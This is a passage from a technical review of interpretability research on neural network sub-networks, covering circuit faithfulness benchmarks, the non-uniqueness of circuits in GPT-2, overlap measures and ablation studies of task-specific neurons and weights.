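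Passing the test proves only that the optimiser found no damaging combination. For their decomposition of the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original output as they gave the optimiser more steps:

| Steps of the optimiser | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition holds up fairly well against a short search but not a long one, so it does not completely separate used from unused computation.

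Complete robustness may also be the wrong goal. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add noise to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, so removing all the pieces doesn't change the output. But an optimiser that removes only the negative ones shifts the output by 0.5, even though no single piece matters. To limit this effect when they evaluate the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit noise in one text.

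They consider it very unlikely that sub-networks found by earlier mask-learning methods would survive adversarial ablation, but they did not run those methods. Gao and colleagues report a similar weakness in their small circuits for Python code, which are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing. This test replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. In early experiments, even part of the test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

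The robustness needed depends on the purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing the combinations of pieces a researcher might realistically remove, on the inputs that matter. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology would need to know that removing the relevant pieces leaves its answers on other subjects unchanged.

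## Whether one task has one sub-network

Studies of circuits usually report one sub-network per task and describe it as the mechanism behind the model's behaviour. That description is too strong if other sub-networks in the same model pass the same tests. In that case, deleting the reported sub-network may leave others that can still do the task.

### Comparing candidates of different sizes

A larger sub-network usually matches the model better, so a comparison at a single size can favour whichever method happens to do well there. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), therefore measured faithfulness at ten densities, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's edges, and drew a curve through the results. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's logit difference that the sub-network recovers while every removed edge carries its signal from a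 second input. If f(k) is the faithfulness at density k, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. A method whose sub-networks matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR can exceed 1 because removing the parts that push the model away from the right answer can leave a sub-network that favours that answer more strongly than the full model does. CPR is therefore suited to finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD to finding everything that influences the model's answer.

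Both scores depend mostly on large sub-networks. Straight lines connect the curve's ten densities, the last two of which are 50% and 100%. Half of the area therefore lies between those two points, and only a tenth lies below a density of 10%. If random edges recovered nothing up to 50% and everything at 100%, their CMD would be 0.75, and the benchmark's random selections scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A method that failed completely up to 1% but matched the model from 2% upwards would score 0.015. Small differences in score between good methods can therefore reflect large differences in performance at the sizes people try to interpret.

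The tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and science questions from ARC. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how often a method ranks a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows this figure in the last column (higher is better) and CMD in the others.

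| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | 0.74 |

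EAP-IG had the best results on average. The masks learned with Li and Janson's method did about as well on indirect objects but worse on multiple choice, and they needed too much memory for the larger models. In the earlier timing tests on GPT-2 small, however, Edge Pruning found much more faithful circuits than attribution scores did. Those tests used a different mask method and plain attribution patching, both at a single density of 3.4%. They also compared probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the difference between two answers.

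Patching one edge at a time measures each edge's effect exactly, yet it did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran this slow method on fewer examples, and the effects of individual edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that other teams have since improved on these results. One team started Edge Pruning from attribution scores, then averaged its output with three kinds of attribution score. On GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43 for indirect objects, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team dropped edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on most tasks, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where attribution patching had scored 0.09.

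None of these scores measures whether two methods pick the same edges, so methods with equal scores may have found quite different sub-networks.

### Two sub-networks with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set out to find different sub-networks for one task. They first ran DiscoGP, the mask-learning method that sets removed edges to zero. Then they repeated the search with an extra penalty for reusing edges from the first result R:

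overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ sigmoid(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, and sigmoid(lₑ) is the probability that the gate on edge e is open. The rest of DiscoGP's loss stays the same.

For indirect object identification in GPT-2, this produced two sub-networks:

| | Sub-network A | Sub-network B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Density | 3.56% | 3.97% |
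| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the leftover network | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sub-networks share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the real overlap is about twice that, though still very small. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, pairs of sub-networks had accuracies of 91% to 100% and overlaps of 5% to 11%.

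The overlap is much higher when measured in attention heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. A and B therefore differ mainly in how their components are connected, and less in which components they use.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. These are the results for indirect objects:

| Search | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 | Edges in at least one |
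|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| With the overlap penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |

Random starts alone already led to very different sub-networks, so the penalty made little difference to the variety. A researcher who publishes the result of a single search is reporting one of many sub-networks it could have found.

Other search methods are also unstable. ACDC's circuit changed when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it tests heads within a layer. Attribution patching selected different edges when they changed the names in the sentences.

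Edge Pruning was more consistent, but only with its original objective, which requires a circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. With that objective, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%. When a circuit only had to give the right name, the figure fell to 6.4%. Chen and colleagues see the stability under the original objective as a side effect of preserving outputs unrelated to the task. But fewer sub-networks can meet a stricter objective, so part of the variety may come from the looser objective.

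### The three-edge sub-network

All 20 sub-networks shared 11 edges, whereas 20 random sets of about 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. With everything except these 11 edges set to zero, the network still answered more than 90% of the sentences correctly. The 11 edges look like a common core, and Chen and colleagues tested whether it was essential.

A search of the 11 edges for the smallest set that still worked found three, with an accuracy of 86.7%. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and then to the output.

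This tiny sub-network probably uses a shortcut, counting how often each name appears. An attention head has separate inputs for choosing which words to attend to and what to copy from them. Here only the copying input receives a signal, so the head can't tell the words apart and must weight them equally. In the original study of this task, Wang and colleagues found that the same head normally lowers the score of a name it attends to. With equal weights, it lowers the score of a repeated name more than that of a name that appears once, which is always the right answer in these sentences.

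The evidence on whether the core is essential is mixed. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Cutting one link in a simple chain would do as much harm as cutting two, so the edges do not form a simple chain. Removing all three from the sub-networks found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, which is close to guessing. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the start, DiscoGP found no sub-network with accuracy above 80%.

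DiscoGP found accurate sub-networks without the core only after Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names. The right name comes first in one half of the sentences and second in the other, and each half had its own sub-networks, at densities below 3.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core only seems indispensable because researchers treat the two halves as one task. However, each half is much easier than the whole. If the right name always comes first, a sub-network can output the first name in the sentence without tracking who gave what to whom. The results show that the model can manage without any single edge, but not that it can do the whole task without the core.

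### Alternatives or backups

Chen and colleagues argue that their sub-networks differ from the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over only after an ablation. In their view, the sub-networks are all active when the model runs normally.

The experiments support only part of this. A and B each work alone, but they are not interchangeable inside the full model. If they were independent routes to the answer, the model could still use B after A was removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46.2%. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both, or the thousands of other edges may interfere with what remains of B. DiscoGP also selects for this result, because it penalises any sub-network if the rest of the model still performs the task without it.

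When everything else is set to zero, A and B may also reach the right answer by a computation the full model does not perform, as the three-edge case suggests. Adversarial ablation would test more directly whether they serve the same function in the full model.

Accuracy is a lenient criterion too. A sentence counts as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one, even if hundreds of other words are more probable than both. A sub-network that barely prefers the right name on every sentence would score 100%, although the full model usually prefers it by a wide margin.

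Most of these results come from GPT-2, and Chen and colleagues also ran their search on Pythia-160M, another small language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence from a larger model, Llama-2 7B, in which several routes write the answer in parallel and can replace one another. This is closer to real redundancy than the case of A and B.

### Why many solutions are to be expected

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument based on counting. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a sub-network's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. They then round every score to the nearest multiple of some small number. If there are more sub-networks of a given size than possible rounded results, at least two sub-networks must produce the same result. If there are many more, some pair with the same result must also have few edges in common.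 Both sub-networks' predictions will match the model's as long as the model's highest-scoring answer leads by more than twice the error in their scores.

Large models have a huge number of sub-networks, but the number of possible results grows exponentially with D, the number of test inputs multiplied by the number of scores compared for each. The proof uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ sub-networks. Even if each score could round to only two values, the counting bound would guarantee a match between two sub-networks only for D below 156, and a test on a thousand sentences has a D of at least 1,000.

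The counting step also shows only that two sub-networks agree with each other. The theorem assumes that both agree with the full model. It also assumes that the effects of edges add up, which is doubtful when a search removes 97% of the edges and so changes which neurons are active. The argument makes alternative sub-networks plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

### When the score prefers the worse sub-network

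When a search can return many sub-networks, researchers usually pick the most faithful one. But Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two equal-sized circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts.

Everything here depends on the meaning of "worse". Geng and colleagues ran each circuit on 100 test prompts, each time with replacement signals from three other prompts. The worse circuit is the one that gave the full model's answer less often, and the model's mistakes count as answers to match. (For completing a range of years, they counted any year later than the first as correct.)

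This measure and faithfulness can give different results without either being wrong. A slight change in probabilities can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers, while a larger change elsewhere may not affect the answer. Circuits could also be paired however small the difference between them. On a task with one answer per prompt, the average loss of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points is about three to six of the 300 runs. The ranking of two circuits that close could easily reverse on another sample of prompts.

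But chance does not explain the largest errors. Geng and colleagues also built circuits without search, by taking published circuits and swapping some of their edges for others. For the task with years, ranking by faithfulness favored the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The average loss with zeros was 25.5 percentage points. This comparison is partly biased against zero ablation, because the test of "worse" always used signals from other prompts, and a circuit that runs well alone need not do well in that setting. Still, it shows that the ranking can depend heavily on the replacement value.

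Changing the faithfulness formula did not solve the problem. Among circuits from the search methods on pretrained models, Geng and colleagues found 1,354 comparisons in which three versions of faithfulness all gave the worse circuit a better score. In 144 of these, the loss was at least five points.

Geng and colleagues tried to correct 100 errors by restoring some of the model's original signals, and succeeded in 96 cases. This is not an estimate of the success rate for errors in general, because the 100 errors were selected. Every pair had to differ by at least half a point, and half of the pairs came from artificial models with known circuits. Sometimes very few signals were responsible. In the cases with the smallest restorations, the typical repair involved 17 connections into a single component.

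A circuit can also give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. The published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the model's answer only 34% of the time. Several automatically found circuits matched it slightly more often, but that does not make them better explanations of how the model completes the task.

### Different prompts, different sub-networks

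In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, many sub-networks handle the same sentences. A task can also lack a single sub-network because the model handles some of the task's examples differently from others. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first checked whether the usual methods would detect this. They mixed two largely unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains.

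They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows their faithfulness on each task:

| Examples used in the search | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did as well on each task as the circuit made for that task, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity circuit and 2% in neither. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

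Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter, such as sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. A transfer failed if the circuit performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

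The seven failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret because it could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, as a sum of three numbers needs more than a sum of two. Results also varied by task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

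The circuits in the seven failed pairs had a median edge overlap of 45%, not much lower than the 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. Edge overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits can replace each other.

Rai and colleagues grouped examples by their contribution scores and found one circuit per group, so that they could separate mechanisms without deciding in advance where to look. The grouping cleanly separated examples of different tasks. It also separated the two variants in all seven failed pairs, but the resulting circuits clearly specialised in only four of those pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method can be used to find possible divisions within a task, but each one needs to be tested separately.

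### Choices in extraction and comparison

A claim that two circuits are alike can depend on details that papers rarely mention, even when the model and prompts are fixed. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They compared an ordinary model with one with 75% of its weights held at zero.

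Many attention heads had equal scores in Sheng and Fu's comparison of two models, so the overlap between the models' most important heads depended on how the program broke ties. It first broke them by the order in which it listed the heads, which favoured the same heads in both models, and the ten most important heads in each model's circuits overlapped by 67% on average. That much overlap suggests that the models solve the task in much the same way, but it fell to 3% when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same circuits and scores.

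They also compared groups of connections, which overlapped by 16%, hardly more than the 15.5% expected from random draws that favour high-scoring groups. An overlap figure means little without such a baseline. Repeated searches in the same model, for example, gave an overlap of 78% to 80%, but the random baseline for that test was 75% to 77%.

Separately trained networks can learn different solutions, so the low overlap between the two models doesn't show that either has several circuits for one task. The result shows how easily a comparison method can produce apparent agreement. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, where they set the cutoff, how they broke ties and what a random selection would score.

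Some conclusions were much more stable than the lists of parts. Sheng and Fu compared the circuit sizes of models that had been trained differently before reinforcement learning. The models ranked in the same order when Sheng and Fu repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. A researcher could therefore reliably report that one model uses a larger circuit than another without knowing exactly which parts each circuit contains.

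### The case for treating a sub-network as informative

More than one set of edges can perform a task, but not every set can. Chen and colleagues regard the sub-networks they found as meaningful, with each one being one of many valid ways to perform the task. Those sub-networks contain only about 3% of the edges, while random selections in the benchmark recovered almost nothing even at much higher densities.

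Searches also tend to find parts that people had identified by other means. *MechRL* trained a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven behaviours not used in training. For the six with published circuits, its results contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named. Removing each circuit from the model eliminated the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it. The overlap with named components is weaker evidence than these tests, because the circuits had about 500 to 1,200 edges and could connect to many of the model's 144 heads. In the benchmark's model with a known circuit, the better methods ranked a true edge above a false one 71% to 81% of the time, which is well above chance but far too low to reconstruct the circuit reliably.

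Researchers can also use a sub-network to make a prediction about the full model, and can check that prediction without assuming that the sub-network is unique. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction from their circuit for nested lists.

Sheng and Fu tested a prediction about proofs that combine two rules, such as one for "and" and one for "or". They identified the parts that appeared in the circuit for the combined proofs but not in the circuits for the separate rules, and removed them from the sparse model after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. When they compared removing smaller sets of these parts with removing similar parts from the rest of the circuit, the set that did more harm varied by task. Removing the full set still mainly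 harmed the combined proofs, so the search had found something specific about how this model combines rules, though another search might have chosen different parts.

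## How far different tasks share neurons and weights

A network that can do two tasks may use the same weights for both, separate weights for each, or a mix of shared and separate weights. Researchers investigate this by counting the neurons or weights that the tasks' sub-networks have in common. They also remove each sub-network in turn and measure the network's performance on every task.

### Overlap and chance

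The usual measures of overlap between two sub-networks A and B are

IoU = (parts in both A and B) / (parts in A or B or both)

IoMin = (parts in both A and B) / (parts in the smaller of the two)

IoU (intersection over union) is also called the Jaccard index. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used both IoU and IoMin, because IoU can mislead when the sub-networks differ in size. In one of the paper's experiments, multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If multiplication had used every weight that addition used, IoU would still have been only 1/3.8, or about 26%, while IoMin would have been 100%.

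Some overlap arises by chance. If A and B are random sets with densities p and q, their expected IoU is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

Two random masks that each keep half of a network overlap by 33%, and two that each keep 0.1% overlap by 0.05%. An overlap of 30% would therefore be strong evidence of sharing between very small masks, but not between large ones.

The realistic maximum overlap is also below 100%, because two searches for the same task rarely find identical sets. When Csordás and colleagues repeated their search on small image classifiers, the two masks for the same task had an average IoU of 93%. The maximum would be far lower for the unstable searches Chen and colleagues ran on GPT-2.

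The measured overlap also depends on whether one counts neurons or weights. Two tasks can use the same neurons but different weights, in which case they share little of the computation.

### Removing each sub-network and testing every task

Overlap does not show whether the shared parts matter, so Csordás and colleagues also tested the effect of removing weights. They trained a network to give the last two digits of two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which works in several steps and carries an internal state from one step to the next. They froze its weights, learned a mask for each sum, and then removed the weights in one mask at a time.

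The table shows the accuracy that remained, in per cent. The whole network scored 100% on both sums, and guessing would give 1%.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 2 | 100 |
| Those for c + d | 99 | 2 |

Removing the weights for one sum lowered the network's score on that sum by an average of 98 points and its score on the other sum by an average of 0.5 points.

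They ran the same test on an LSTM that either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. An extra input specified which operation to perform.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Those for addition | 2 | 6 |
| Those for multiplication | 1 | 2 |

Here too, removing an operation's own weights lowered its score by 98 points on average. Removing the other operation's weights lowered it by 96.5 points, so very little of the damage was specific to one operation. A researcher who measured only the task whose weights were removed would see a 98-point drop in both experiments and could not distinguish them.

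Keeping a sub-network and removing the rest would not have revealed the difference either. With only the weights for addition, the second LSTM scored 100% on addition and 3% on multiplication, which makes the two operations look separate.

Removing one task's weights can also affect the other task more than the reverse, so both directions need testing. In a feedforward network, which passes signals through its layers only once, removing the weights for addition left accuracy at 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing the larger set of weights for multiplication left accuracy at 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication.

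If removing a set of weights harms two tasks, the tasks may share essential weights, or the network may break when it loses that many weights of any kind. Removing a random set of the same size, the control that Li and Subramani used, helps to distinguish these cases, as does testing a third, unrelated task. If a network used a single adder for two addition tasks, removing it would ruin both, and only performance on the unrelated task would show that the rest of the network still worked.

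### The same operation learned twice

In the first experiment, the LSTM learned addition twice, although one adder could have computed both sums because the operation and the range of numbers were the same. Csordás and colleagues checked several possible reasons for this.

A network cannot easily use one adder for two sums at once. They therefore trained a version that received the two pairs of numbers one after the other, but it also learned separate adders. Accuracy on one sum was still 96% to 99% after the other sum's weights were removed.

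The separation might also have existed only at the inputs and outputs, which the two sums could not share. To test this, they removed weights only from the hidden part of the LSTM and kept the input and output weights that either sum needed. Accuracy fell to 16% on the sum whose weights were missing and stayed at 97% or higher on the other. The two sums were less separate in a feedforward network, where accuracy was about 8% on one and 62% on the other.

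In one exception, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers completely unmasked, and accuracy was around 90% on both sums even though one sum's hidden weights were missing. The networks seem to have contained spare routes, like the alternative sub-networks in GPT-2. The researchers could not explain why these routes worked only with the extra input and output weights.

The method might also have been unable to detect sharing. To check this, the researchers copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, so that the hidden layers of a feedforward network received the same signals for both sums. The two sums' masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

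Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on 11 tasks, one at a time, using pictures of handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. They trained weights and masks together and gave each task a new first layer, which could undo the shuffling, so all later layers could in principle stay the same. Less than 20% of the weights were shared while the network still had free capacity. Sharing rose substantially in the later layers when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for weights already in use. The network could therefore reuse weights, but ordinary training led to little reuse.

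Their explanation is that reuse requires routing. To use one adder twice, a network must bring each pair of numbers to the adder in the same form and then send the results to different outputs. The weights that move the numbers also transform them, and training has no particular tendency to separate the two functions. In these experiments, sharing depended more on whether tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation.

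### Separate parts for sub-tasks

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for the parts of a network that handle the components of a single task. The network saw four images and had to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. The task therefore combined two sub-tasks, detecting whether one shape is inside another and detecting whether the shapes touch. Two other tasks each combined one of these sub-tasks with detecting the number of shapes.

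The image classifiers were ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50. For language, Lepori and colleagues used BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer, which had to find the odd sentence out based on whether a subject and its verb, or a noun and a word such as "themselves", were singular or plural.

For each sub-task they proceeded as follows:

1. Train three networks on the full task and freeze their weights.
2. Learn a small mask on problems that depend only on the chosen sub-task, such as "inside".
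3. Keep only the weights in the mask, and compare accuracy on problems where the odd image breaks the "inside" rule with accuracy where it breaks the "contact" rule.
4. Remove those weights from the full network and make the same comparison.

If the network has a separate part for "inside", the sub-network should do better on "inside" problems, and the network without it should do better on "contact" problems.

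The sub-networks did significantly better on their own sub-task in all 16 combinations of network type, task and sub-task, but the removal test gave a significant difference in only eight. In ResNet50, for example, both sub-tasks of the inside-and-number task had separable parts, but neither sub-task of the inside-and-contact task clearly did.

Removing a sub-network is a more informative test than running it alone, as a control with random weights shows. Lepori and colleagues repeated the search on untrained networks and again found sub-networks that handled one sub-task and not the other. But removing one of these did not selectively impair its sub-task. ResNet50's accuracy fell to chance on everything, and BERT-Small often did better on the sub-task whose sub-network had been removed. The search can therefore produce a sub-network that performs selectively in isolation, even without training.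 Three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from those of random networks.

The control with random networks has a weakness. For every trained network and sub-task, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings and chose the one that caused the most selective damage on validation data. They then used those settings on the random networks. A separate search for the random networks might have narrowed the gap.

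The masks also differed greatly in size. For the number-and-contact task in ResNet50, the "contact" masks contained 6 to 8 million weights in two of the three networks, while the "number" masks contained fewer than 0.7 million. Removing the masked weights gave strong evidence of a separate part for "contact" but little for "number". Lepori and colleagues suggest that a small sub-network handles "contact" and that "number" is more spread out, but the difference in damage may partly reflect how many weights each mask removed.

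These results are compatible with the failure to reuse an adder, because the two studies tested different things. Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses the same weights for one operation in two places, while Lepori and colleagues tested whether it uses different weights for two different operations. A network that learns a new copy of each operation wherever it needs one will keep different operations separate without reusing weights for the same operation. Csordás and colleagues also found some separation between different operations, at least between addition and multiplication in the feedforward network.

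Researchers disagree most about whether networks solve new problems by combining reusable parts. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They then learned a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands appeared in combinations. The resulting sub-network did poorly on combinations with "jump", although the full network handled them. They concluded that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. Lepori and colleagues object that nobody had searched for the part that performs "twice". Their own experiments found parts for sub-tasks, but each network learned only one combination, so the experiments did not test whether the same part works in several combinations.

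### When removing a few neurons makes a model collapse

Recent work has applied removal tests to much larger models. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, two specialised in mathematics and two in programming. They gave each MLP neuron a selectivity score:

S = (average activity on the target task − average activity on other text) / standard deviation

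The other text consisted of questions about short passages and everyday conversations. The researchers deleted neurons from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, without retraining the models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, which were school mathematics for the mathematics models and short Python functions for the programming models.

| Neurons deleted | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Programming, 7B | Programming, 1.5B |
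|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| Least selective 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| Least selective 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| Most selective 10% | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Deleting random neurons did more harm than deleting the same number of the least selective ones, in all four models and at every density, so the score carries some information about a neuron's importance. On the target tasks, Siam and colleagues did not directly compare random deletion with deletion of the most selective neurons, so it is unclear how much of the collapse is due to the choice of neurons.

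A model that loses neurons it needs for all language also fails at mathematics, so the collapse by itself is not the strong evidence of task-specific neurons that they consider it to be. After the deletions, the models often produced incoherent text or repeated the same symbols, which suggests damage to more than arithmetic. Any claim of specificity therefore depends on how the same models performed on other tasks.

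Siam and colleagues tested this by comparing the pruned models' responses to the original models' responses, both in conversation and on questions about a passage. Similarity stayed fairly stable when they deleted the most selective 10% of neurons, and fell further when they deleted the least selective ones. If the deleted neurons had been essential for all language, these responses should have become incoherent too. The result is evidence of specificity, but similarity is a lenient measure, because an answer with the wrong name or date can still closely resemble the original.

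It is also unclear what the neurons are specific to. Siam and colleagues left programming out of the comparison text for the mathematics models, and mathematics out of that for the programming models, because the two skills may overlap. The deleted neurons might therefore be used for symbols and numbers in general. They might also be used for long, step-by-step answers, which the comparison tasks hardly require. Measuring accuracy on programming and on a long writing task after deleting the "mathematics" neurons would help separate these possibilities.

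### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues tested many more pairs of tasks. The 46 tasks came from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six language models. They then replaced those neurons' activations while each model did a different task.

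Replacing the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on another by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The neurons for language were the most specific. Replacing them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks from other domains. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

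How much the tasks' neurons overlap depends heavily on how many neurons one selects. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses, in percentage points, are for Qwen2.5-32B. The overlaps expected by chance come from the formula for random sets.

| Neurons selected | Overlap by chance | Overlap, different domains | Overlap, same domain | Loss, different domains | Loss, same domain |
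|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 1.2 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 2.0 | 18.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.2 | 29.0 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 16.6 | 43.0 |

Han and colleagues describe the domains as relying on largely distinct neurons. The overlap of 3.0% is small, but it is about 60 times what chance would produce. In the smallest model, where the top 0.1% is 1,311 neurons, tasks from different domains shared about 80, while random sets of that size would share one or two. At the top 5%, tasks from different domains overlapped nearly as much as tasks from the same domain, so specialisation is strongest among the few neurons with the highest scores.

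The losses in other domains also grew from 1.2 to 16.6 points as the selection widened. Siam and colleagues deleted twice the largest share in this table. They used different models and a different score, so the figures are not directly comparable, but considerable general damage from a deletion that large would not be surprising.

The experiment's design partly favours finding separate neurons for different tasks. Attribution patching gives low scores to neurons that are equally active on both versions of a problem, so it tends to leave out neurons used for all language. The replacement activations also came from another version of the problem being tested, so replacing the activation of a general language neuron would do little damage even if the model depended on it.

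Han and colleagues repeated the test by zeroing the neurons, which would expose such dependence. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the neurons for language tasks lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 in other domains. Zeroing those for formal reasoning lowered scores by 6.2 points on other formal reasoning tasks and by 0.7 in other domains. The selected neurons are therefore mostly specific to their domain, although their effects are much smaller under this test. The method did not look for neurons that serve every task, so how much of the rest of the model they make up remains unknown.

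Tasks in the same domain might also share neurons because their prompts are alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity. The effect was much weaker with the measure based on whole sentences (0.14) than with the three based on single words (0.38 to 0.47), so similar wording probably explains part of the pattern.

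As another control, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This counts against the idea that the prompts alone create the domains. But GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so its lack of ability may not be the only reason for the difference.

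### A network that shares almost everything

The results were very different for a small network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026), each task was to find one species, such as a crab or an octopus, which the simulator represented as a coloured object. The network had learned from rewards for successful actions (reinforcement learning). It received the same observations in every task, plus a label with one input per species, set to 1 for the target species and 0 for the others.

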